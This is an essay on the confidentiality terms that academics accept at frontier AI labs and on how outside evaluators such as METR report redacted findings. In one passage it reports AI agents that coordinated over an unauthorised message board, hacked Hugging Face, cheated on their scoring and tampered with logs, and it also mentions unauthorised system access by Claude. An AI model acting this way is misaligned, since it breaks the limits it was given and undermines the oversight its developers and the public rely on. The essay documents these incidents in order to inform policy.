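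It is unclear what to count as unpublished research. A visiting professor may learn more from a failed two-day experiment than from a finished project, but few people would call the experiment an unpublished paper. Some work also goes unpublished because it is dull or wrong.

In medicine, researchers can check how many drug trials get published, because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States have to register their trials with the regulator, whatever the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 registered trials with the medical journals. The journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive. Of the other 36, they had not published 22, and had published 11 in a form that made them look positive. Someone who had read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial succeeded.

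Nobody keeps a register of AI safety experiments. A lab could still publish how many papers its staff submitted for review each year and how many it approved, delayed or refused. Those figures would miss projects that staff never wrote up, but they would be much more useful than a count of published papers.

### Two surveys of life scientists

Surveys of researchers are another way to learn about withheld research. In two large American surveys, biologists and medical researchers answered questions about secrecy. Both groups began working closely with companies long before AI researchers did.

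*Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal, Campbell and colleagues, 1997) surveyed 3,394 faculty members at the 50 universities that received the most National Institutes of Health funding. About 64% replied. Roughly 20% of respondents had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. They did so to apply for or negotiate patents, settle disputes over ownership, protect a scientific lead or slow the spread of results they didn't like. About 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists.

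Blumenthal and colleagues used the survey to compare scientists with and without industry ties. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the odds of a delay were about a third higher for scientists in research relationships with companies and about three times as high for those commercialising their own research. The ties may not have caused all of the difference, since a valuable result attracts companies and also gives a scientist more reason to keep it quiet.

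Campbell and colleagues (2002), in *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics*, studied what happens after publication, when another scientist asks for the data or materials behind a paper. They surveyed faculty at 100 universities in 2000, again with a response rate of 64%, and focused on 1,240 geneticists. Of those who had asked colleagues for data or materials, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, though colleagues had refused only 10% of all requests. Because of refusals, 28% of the geneticists had been unable to confirm published research.

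Both the 47% and the 10% are correct, but they measure different things. The 1997 figure of 20% is also a share of people. If each of those scientists had finished ten papers and the ones who delayed had held back one each, only 2% of the papers would have been late. So the survey doesn't show that academics with industry ties hide a fifth of their results, or that AI labs do.

Among the geneticists who had withheld data, 80% said it took too much effort to produce. Many also wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish (64%) or their own (53%). Academics evidently leave a good deal unshared even when no contract requires it, as with Aaronson's unwritten paper.

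The comparison with frontier labs is weakest on who decides what to publish. Most of the scientists in these surveys worked for universities and controlled their own papers, while a professor employed by a lab needs its permission. That alone suggests that labs withhold more. A six-month delay also matters more in AI, where a result can be out of date by the time it appears. On the other hand, patents were a major reason for delay in the life sciences but matter less for most safety papers. Both surveys are more than 20 years old and rely on what people were willing to admit.

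Nobody appears to have published a similar survey of people who have worked on safety at frontier labs. Such a survey could avoid asking for secrets by asking former employees only how many projects they finished, how many were published, how long the others were delayed and what reason they heard. But under an NDA as broad as Google's old one, even the number of unpublished projects could be confidential, so they might need the lab's permission to answer.

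## How much of what insiders know about risk reaches public debate

Few citizens or legislators read research papers. They learn about the dangers at a frontier lab mostly from the lab's own announcements, from leaks and from the few outsiders it has let in. Professors who have returned from a lab could also inform them, but there is little record of professors doing so. Outside evaluators are easier to study, because they publish reports and usually say what they had to leave out.

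### What the labs disclose themselves

The best-known measure of the companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. It awards a company up to 100 points for disclosing how it builds its main model, how the model works and how people use it. The highest scores that first year ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

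*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues), the latest edition, came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. The average score fell to about 40, from 58 in 2024. This edition also changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't only reflect companies becoming more secretive.

For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies each submitted a report on their own model, and the Stanford team prepared the other six reports.

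| Company | Score out of 100 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | IBM |
| Anthropic | 46 | The index team |
| Google | 41 | Google |
| OpenAI | 35 | OpenAI |
| xAI | 14 | The index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | The index team |

xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. But a high score isn't a sign of safety. The index rewards a company for disclosing something, whether or not the news is good, and IBM doesn't build the most capable models. The scores are also old by now. The team assessed Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all of which the labs have since replaced.

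One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses this and states that the scores were final before he started and that a colleague independently reviewed his work.

Labs sometimes publish damaging facts about themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic released a long report on the risks from its models. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", and disclosed a powerful model that it has no plans to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights another disclosure, a gap of about eleven months in the filters meant to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon.

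Anthropic removed some material from the public version of that report. Readers can't tell from the public version alone whether the missing parts would change their minds, so they need to hear from someone who has read both versions.

### What Reuters reported in October 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access to confidential information. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. He also said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence".

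On 13 October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

The labs were afraid that embedded evaluators would take their secrets to a rival. Some proposed having lab employees watch the evaluators, or barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Both measures would probably make leaks less likely. But an employee may be less frank with an evaluator if someone from management is in the room, and an evaluator who sees only one lab can't easily tell whether its problems are unusual.

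Fear of leaks is reasonable. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The sources were anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. That exception could matter quite a lot, because the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, Accenture's AI company Faculty, was new to the role. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. The terms evidently vary, since Reuters also saw a contract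 stating that labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

A third person told Reuters that information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Suppose a lab measures how much its newest model speeds up its own research. The public would want to know the result because AI that rapidly improves AI could become hard to control, but competitors could use it to judge whether that way of using models is worth copying. Even a lab that wants to inform the public can't publish the figure without also giving it to competitors.

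In March, METR (2026) commented on five cuts that Anthropic made to a report about its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property.

### Three of METR's investigations

METR worked under quite different conditions for three of the reports it published on OpenAI and Anthropic between August and November 2026.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
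|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI agents that hacked Hugging Face | Risk from misaligned models | How fast AI is speeding up AI research |
| What METR saw | Records of the agents' behaviour, over six days on site | The internal version of Anthropic's risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over 11 weeks |
| The lab's power over the text | Could redact | Could redact or veto | Could redact |
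| What the lab removed | Nothing else important, except where METR said so | Nothing from METR's review | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had been doing and why. They were able to publish a great deal in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), including how many agents took part, how they organised themselves, and extracts from their written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was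 scoring the test.

Greenblatt (2026) adds in his own summary that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days working out how to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI had just published its own account of the HuggingFace hack when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI had mostly left the questions he cared about unanswered. He found METR's report far more revealing. A month later, METR's president discussed the incident before a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In this case, knowledge from inside a lab reached legislators within about three months.

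METR's access was more limited than its freedom to publish. It looked mostly at a single week in July, and OpenAI had cut off access to the model responsible for most of the activity, so METR couldn't question it. There were too many records for people to read, so METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to help, and one of the resulting analyses made a plainly malicious act sound innocent. OpenAI did let the investigators return twice when the data from their first visit was inadequate.

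The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used much less evidence. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. (Barnes is the METR founder who once signed OpenAI's exit agreement.) They had agreed their terms before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, so Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It asked only for minor changes, and METR didn't alter any conclusions.

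METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

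The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So anyone who relied on the public version probably overestimated the monitoring. Readers of METR's review can now correct for that, but they have to guess by how much.

The November investigation had the widest access and the most evidence removed. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wrote in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration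 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic had removed most of the supporting evidence, however, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

This outcome is compatible with a close reading of Amodei's promise. He had said evaluators should control their key findings, which is different from controlling the evidence for them.

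The subject matter probably explains much of the difference from August. The records of the Hugging Face attack showed what some agents had done to another company, and a competitor couldn't use them to build a better model. The material missing in November included measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks in Anthropic's research, which a competitor would find very useful.

### Conclusions without public evidence

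Anthropic's August report shows how cutting text can change the meaning of a published sentence. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it added that the overall figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was true, but most readers would have imagined a number well below 1.97.

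In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

How far to trust a conclusion like METR's depends partly on how much of it the remaining public evidence supports. For the November estimate, some of that evidence is quite good. METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number:

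| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

A sceptic who ignores everything she can't see gets a range of roughly 1.1 to 2.9, while someone who trusts METR completely gets about 1.3 to 3. These ranges are nearly the same, so the redactions have little effect on the headline figure. They probably matter more for METR's guess that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up, because benchmark scores show how fast models improved but not why.

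The uncertainty tends to disappear as the news spreads. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary for a news story, but it omits that the claim applies only to well-specified tasks, and a legislator who reads only the summary won't know that the evidence is mostly secret.

Readers also benefit from knowing what the evaluator was free to say. Suppose labs commission ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and veto three of the critical ones. Six of the seven published reviews (86%) are then favourable, compared with 60% of all ten, even if every published review is honest. Letting companies withdraw quietly can have the same effect. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could redact material and leave without the public being told, though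 they had no power to approve the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part to the end, but outsiders can't know whether any other company dropped out.

For the same reason, criticism that survives a lab's review deserves more trust than praise. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. When it calls a report far from adequate, it is therefore unlikely to be saying so to please Anthropic. Its agreement that the risk is low is less reassuring. METR also has an incentive to be harsh, since it raises money to study AI risks and had secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but its donors presumably also want it to be accurate.

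The evaluator may also lack independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. One member of the November investigation team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict check the work.

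Gyges is right that METR can't force a lab to do anything. Midway through the November project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR could disclose this, but it couldn't carry out the check itself. "No meaningful check" still seems too strong, because METR's work has changed what the public knows. While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found a batch that its own search had missed. Those records showed a fourth case of Claude getting into outside computer systems without permission, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In May, METR (2026) also said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of an earlier risk report in the ways its updated review anticipated.

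A description of what is missing may be the most useful thing an evaluator can publish about secret evidence. In 2025, when a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR informally listed the redactions, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said none had affected the conclusions. The November report has a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed, but they can see which claims depend on it, and another evaluator with access could later check those claims.

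### An evaluator and a returned professor

Government evaluators depend on the labs' goodwill too. In September Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Later that month Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute wouldn't get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute did eventually get OpenAI's models, and it published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

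A returned professor has some advantages over all these evaluators, but fewer rights.

| | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Professor after two years as an employee |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Data and interviews on an agreed question, for 11 weeks | Everyday work, often in a single team |
| Publishing conclusions | Free to publish the main ones | Risky if they rest on confidential information |
| Publishing evidence | The lab can remove anything non-public | Needs the lab's permission |
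| Saying that evidence is missing | An agreed right | Usually no such right |
| How long the duties last | Depends on contracts that are mostly private | Often no time limit |
| Dependence on the lab | Needs it for future access | Has a university salary, but may want access, funding or another leave |

The professor probably understands some things better than METR does, because she has been at the lab on days when nobody was preparing for a visit and knows which rules people follow and which they ignore. METR had to rely on what Anthropic gave it and what the company's staff chose to say. But METR could ask for data from across the company, whereas a professor on one research team may never have seen how another team monitors its models.

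They differ most in what they may say afterwards. METR could tell the public that private examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. A professor who wrote the same about her old lab would probably breach her NDA. If she is free to criticise the lab, she could say that its monitoring looks weak on the public evidence, but readers could not tell whether this reflected informed judgement or a general dislike of AI companies.

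A Senate committee that invited both the professor and METR's president would therefore learn more from METR's president, at least in an open hearing. He or she could talk about the 1,200 agents and the message board because METR had already published those facts. The professor could use only published papers and her general expertise, and could not share anything else she had learned at the lab.

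A professor who has left a frontier AI lab can't easily get round her duty of confidentiality by passing what she knows to METR. An evaluator inside the lab can interview her former colleagues because the lab has agreed to it, but she would need the lab's consent before telling that evaluator anything confidential.

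## Whether academics should accept these restrictions, and on what terms

A professor can avoid all these duties by turning the job down. The case for taking it anyway goes roughly like this:

1. A lab won't admit people who may reveal its methods.
2. Some of what she would learn is dangerous to publish.
3. Her colleagues will speak frankly only if they trust her to keep quiet.
4. So a professor bound by an NDA still brings home more than one who never went.

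### Getting inside

The first premise is true today, but a law could change that. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which from January 2028 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an organisation run by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes such audits and endorsed the bill. If the law can require labs to admit auditors, outsiders may not need to accept whatever terms a lab offers.

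Audits won't replace professors, though. An auditor checks whether a company followed its rules but doesn't spend two years learning how the company's experiments go wrong. AVERI argues in its framework that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information, so auditors will presumably have to keep secrets too.

Anyone who wants to do research inside a lab will therefore have to accept some confidentiality, but they can negotiate how much. Labs want professors too. As Tiku points out, an academic who joins a company keeps some of the authority of an outside expert, which benefits the company.

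### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

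A good argument for secrecy here is that a full description could help attackers before banks and hospitals have replaced their software. Even the two labs, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

Anthropic's earlier conduct also makes the explanation more believable. In July, it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use.

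But even justified secrecy has drawbacks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because researchers can share the code and anyone can check that it recovers keys. Human experts often need to check subtler results, even those with a machine-checkable proof, because someone has to confirm that the proof is of the right statement. Independent cryptographers can't check the December findings in either way.

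The public also had little information. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The notices may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders lacked the details to tell. The article also objects that knowledge of where encryption fails is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

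The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of the field, published her view the day before the labs' announcement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and protect themselves. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing down research, which she opposes. In her view cryptography is strong largely because of decades of open inquiry, independent review and attempts to break it. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

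The labs cited Goldwasser to defend continuing their research. She also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, withholding them only gives people time to replace vulnerable systems, and there is little reason to keep withholding them after that. The labs have not said when, or whether, they will publish. Danger is a good reason to delay publication, even for several years, but not to ban it permanently.

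A professor who had helped find these weaknesses ought to keep quiet about them on campus, whatever her contract said. Even advising a student not to build a thesis on a particular algorithm might reveal a weakness in it. Few safety results need this secrecy. A criminal could not use the finding that a training method fails on large models, for example. Anthropic itself gave intellectual property as the reason for most of the cuts that METR discussed in March.

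### Frank colleagues

Researchers are unlikely to admit a mistake in a meeting if they expect to read about it in a visitor's next paper. But many people keep such conversations private for their own reasons. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by a former researcher, quotes no private remarks without permission. The writer acknowledges that this meant leaving out supporting material, and that readers can't verify what remains. When the security researcher Nicholas Carlini left DeepMind to spend a year at Anthropic, he told colleagues how DeepMind could better support security and privacy research. He kept the details of his complaints out of his post, *Career update*, because he saw no compelling public interest in them.

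Both may also have been under NDAs, so they might have been less discreet without one. Still, the need for frank conversation is a much stronger reason to keep who said what confidential than to hide the result of an experiment, which doesn't depend on who took part in the conversation.

Some people doubt that visitors hear frank conversation. Near the end of his leave, Aaronson wrote that in two years at OpenAI he had never found a smoke-filled room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. A reader, John Schilling, replied that if such a room existed, Aaronson would have had to sign an NDA forbidding him to mention it before he was let in. Aaronson answered that he had deliberately not ruled the room out, but that sincerity was by far the simpler explanation. He is probably right, but his readers have to rely on his judgement of people he liked, which is weaker evidence than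 documents would be.

### Does she bring more home?

David Duvenaud's career supports the last step of the argument. After his sabbatical at Anthropic, he gave a public lecture in Toronto on tests for dangerous abilities, *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals* (University of Toronto, 2025). Someone who had only read the published papers could have lectured on the same subject, but would probably have known less about which tests matter.

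Not everyone comes back, however. Zhang reports that Joey Gonzalez of Berkeley told The Information he would find it very hard to return to graduate students with little equipment once he could use industry's research resources. If professors on leave stayed in industry as often as the AI researchers in the working paper mentioned earlier, which they may not, a department that granted ten professors leave would eventually get about three back.

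The professor might have spent those two years on campus publishing everything she found, supervising students and criticising the labs. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that outside organisations such as METR significantly shape public discussion of AI risk. A professor who joins a lab to raise the alarm may not get the chance. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons for doubt: access to secrets depends on seniority, an insider can sound the alarm only once, and the warning has to be clear.

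So the argument works best for a professor who really does intend to return, and whose research needs something that her university can't provide.

### The case for refusing

Opponents of these restrictions have three main arguments, and the first is that safety findings are a public good. If one lab discovers that a safety method fails, every other lab can use that knowledge without taking it away from the first. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, warns that AI researchers' move into industry may speed up commercialisation but weaken knowledge spillovers, the benefits of research to people who didn't do it. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) recalls that, before ChatGPT, it was generally understood that academics who joined tech companies could still publish. The companies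 have published less since competition intensified.

A lab can reply that it paid for the experiments and would run fewer of them if its rivals got the results free. That is a fair point about techniques that also make a model more useful. It is less convincing when the finding is, for example, that a model deceives its users, because the lab needs to know this about its own product whether or not it shares it. The lab may even gain from sharing the finding, since a disaster at a rival could bring stricter rules for the whole industry.

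The second argument is that companies shouldn't control the evidence by which the public judges them. Kyle Saunders's *What OpenAI Stopped Studying* lists research that OpenAI dropped, including studies of how AI use differs between cities and the countryside and what ChatGPT recommends to young people who ask about careers. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so his account is hard to check. He didn't much blame them, and compared them to Exxon, which wouldn't let its staff write whatever they wanted about climate change.

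A professor who turns down a job at OpenAI doesn't make the company's data any more public, and leaves it with one fewer person inside asking to publish. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University, defends his team's work by saying that publishing quickly helps governments and businesses act "while the window for making decisions is still open". Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation on AI and work, expects the economists who have joined Anthropic and Google to push for more data. She also thinks it will be a loss if they can't speak freely, because the public trusts few experts. Universities don't always study what companies neglect, either. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and harms such as persuasion and misinformation.

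A well-known economist's presence at a company changes how people read what the company publishes. A reassuring report on jobs is more persuasive with her name on it. If the company would have stopped her from publishing an alarming one, her name misleads readers, even if she is honest.

The third argument is that an academic has authority because she is free to report what she finds. In September 2026, Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explained why they had decided against working at the labs. They worry less about any single contract than about a "Silicon Tower", in which knowledge of AI is increasingly concentrated as their friends and colleagues leave for the companies. They fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

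Part of their evidence could support the opposite choice. They cite OpenAI's finding that AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. A scholar who has never worked that way may have trouble advising a government about it. Her leave could strengthen or weaken the Silicon Tower, depending on whether she returns and what she is allowed to say when she does. Their concern is therefore also a reason to negotiate better contracts.

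Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School went further in May 2026 and announced that he would never work for a big tech company. He told Tiku that even the prospect of a job can narrow what researchers study and recommend. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he said most people on the floor had some idea of one day working for Anthropic. Staying at a university therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A friend who works in Congress had told Casper that legislators prefer to hear from experts with some tie to industry, so his choice may limit his influence on them.

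Companies also tend to recruit researchers with little bargaining power. Schneier's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers ten years in with average citations. Many in the early-career group won't have tenure.

### Where the two sides disagree

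Hardly anyone on either side thinks a returning professor should publish a lab's training recipe. The AAUP's principles, for example, allow confidentiality for explicitly proprietary material. The two sides disagree mostly about criticism of the lab, unpublished safety results and how long the duty of confidentiality should last.

The arguments for accepting restrictions do little to justify limits on criticism. An opinion about a published report doesn't reveal methods, help attackers or betray colleagues. A manager might feel awkward around a future critic, but that hardly justifies a lifelong ban. Aaronson defended his time at OpenAI and remained open to similar arrangements. But he wrote that he never wanted to sign a non-disparagement agreement, speak for an organisation or censor what he could say about the central problems he worked on, and Casper could agree with all of that.

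Restrictions on unpublished safety results are harder to judge, because the same experiment can have both public and commercial value. A single NDA with no end date restricts everything it covers indefinitely, although most technical information loses its value within a few years. A private conversation may deserve protection for longer, and a dangerous finding needs it until people have fixed the problem.

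### Terms worth asking for

The table covers what is publicly known. A famous professor may have negotiated better terms and kept them private.

| Term | What it would release | What it costs the lab | Has anyone obtained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No non-disparagement clause | Criticism based on public facts | Some bad publicity | Largely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have dropped or shortened their standard clauses, at least for new staff |
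| A review deadline | Papers stuck in approval | Staff time, and less control over timing | Universities have it from research sponsors. No professor employed by a frontier lab has reported getting it |
| A safety exception | Serious risks and failed safety methods | Rivals learn something, and she may misjudge the danger | In part. Anthropic has promised that non-disparagement clauses won't stop people raising safety concerns, but this doesn't release confidential results |
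| An end date | Old results and ordinary facts about the company | Little, if trade secrets stay protected | Seldom. Nearly all the agreements that Hrdy and Seaman studied had no time limit |
| Written exceptions for teaching | Advice to students that draws on what she learned | Very little, if she still may not reveal secrets | Unknown. Barak and Grosse teach while working at labs, but their contracts aren't public |
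| Public disclosure of the terms | The restrictions themselves | Other recruits will ask for the same terms | In part. Anthropic lets people reveal that they signed a non-disparagement agreement |

A review deadline gives a professor little protection unless the contract also limits the grounds for objecting, because the lab could refuse on the last day. The professor might ask the lab to reply within 30 days, with silence counting as consent, and to identify the exact sentences it considers confidential. The lab could fairly ask for more time if a paper would expose a weakness in a system that people are using. The contract should then require the lab to reconsider the delay at fixed intervals, such as every six months.

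The safety exception is the hardest to negotiate. The lab will fear, much as with the last of the Right to Warn principles, that she would decide for herself what counts as safety. A narrower version might have a better chance if it let her report that a published safety method fails, and roughly why, without disclosing the model's size, the training data or the failure rates. In the earlier example, she could then save the student two years by explaining why the method failed. The real disadvantage for the lab is that rivals would also be spared a failed experiment. If the two sides can't agree whether a result qualifies, an outside expert bound by confidentiality could decide.

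If confidentiality ended two years after an academic left the lab, they could probably then discuss most of what they wanted to. The lab's lawyers may object that an end date could suggest the company no longer takes reasonable steps to protect its secrets. The contract can address this by keeping trade secrets confidential after the two years. It can do the same for dangerous details of problems that nobody has yet fixed.

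The teaching exception may be the best one to negotiate for, because the lab would give up only a claim it would have trouble proving anyway. Where an NDA forbids "use", one sentence could allow a professor to rely on her memory and judgement in teaching and supervision, provided she discloses nothing confidential. The student still wouldn't learn why the project was likely to fail, so the safety exception is still needed.

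The other terms of a professor's agreement with a lab are more useful if the professor is allowed to publish them. Readers would then know how to interpret the professor's silence, and the next recruit would know what to ask for.

A professor has the most bargaining power before she accepts the offer, though a junior professor may have little even then. Her university could negotiate for her. Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A university with a programme like this could refuse to approve leave at a lab unless the lab signs a standard page of terms on publishing and teaching.

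A university may be reluctant to set conditions on leave, because a professor who is refused leave can resign and a lab may prefer to recruit from a university with fewer conditions. Universities also want things from the labs. Stanford, whose communications staff dispute that professors' departures are harmful, signed an agreement with Anthropic last summer that gives its students and professors access to Claude. Anthropic is also offering $200 million to the social sciences. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2026) warns that this money may have drawbacks. Labs would find it harder to avoid a group of large universities that adopted the same terms than a single university.

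For a tenured professor who plans to return, taking the job seems defensible if the contract lets her criticize the lab after she leaves and tell people what she signed. Labs have already made some concessions on both, so she should be suspicious of one that refuses. She should push hard for the teaching exception and the review deadline, and would be lucky to get a safety exception. Someone without tenure has more reason to insist on the deadline, because she may need the papers she writes at the lab to get her next job.
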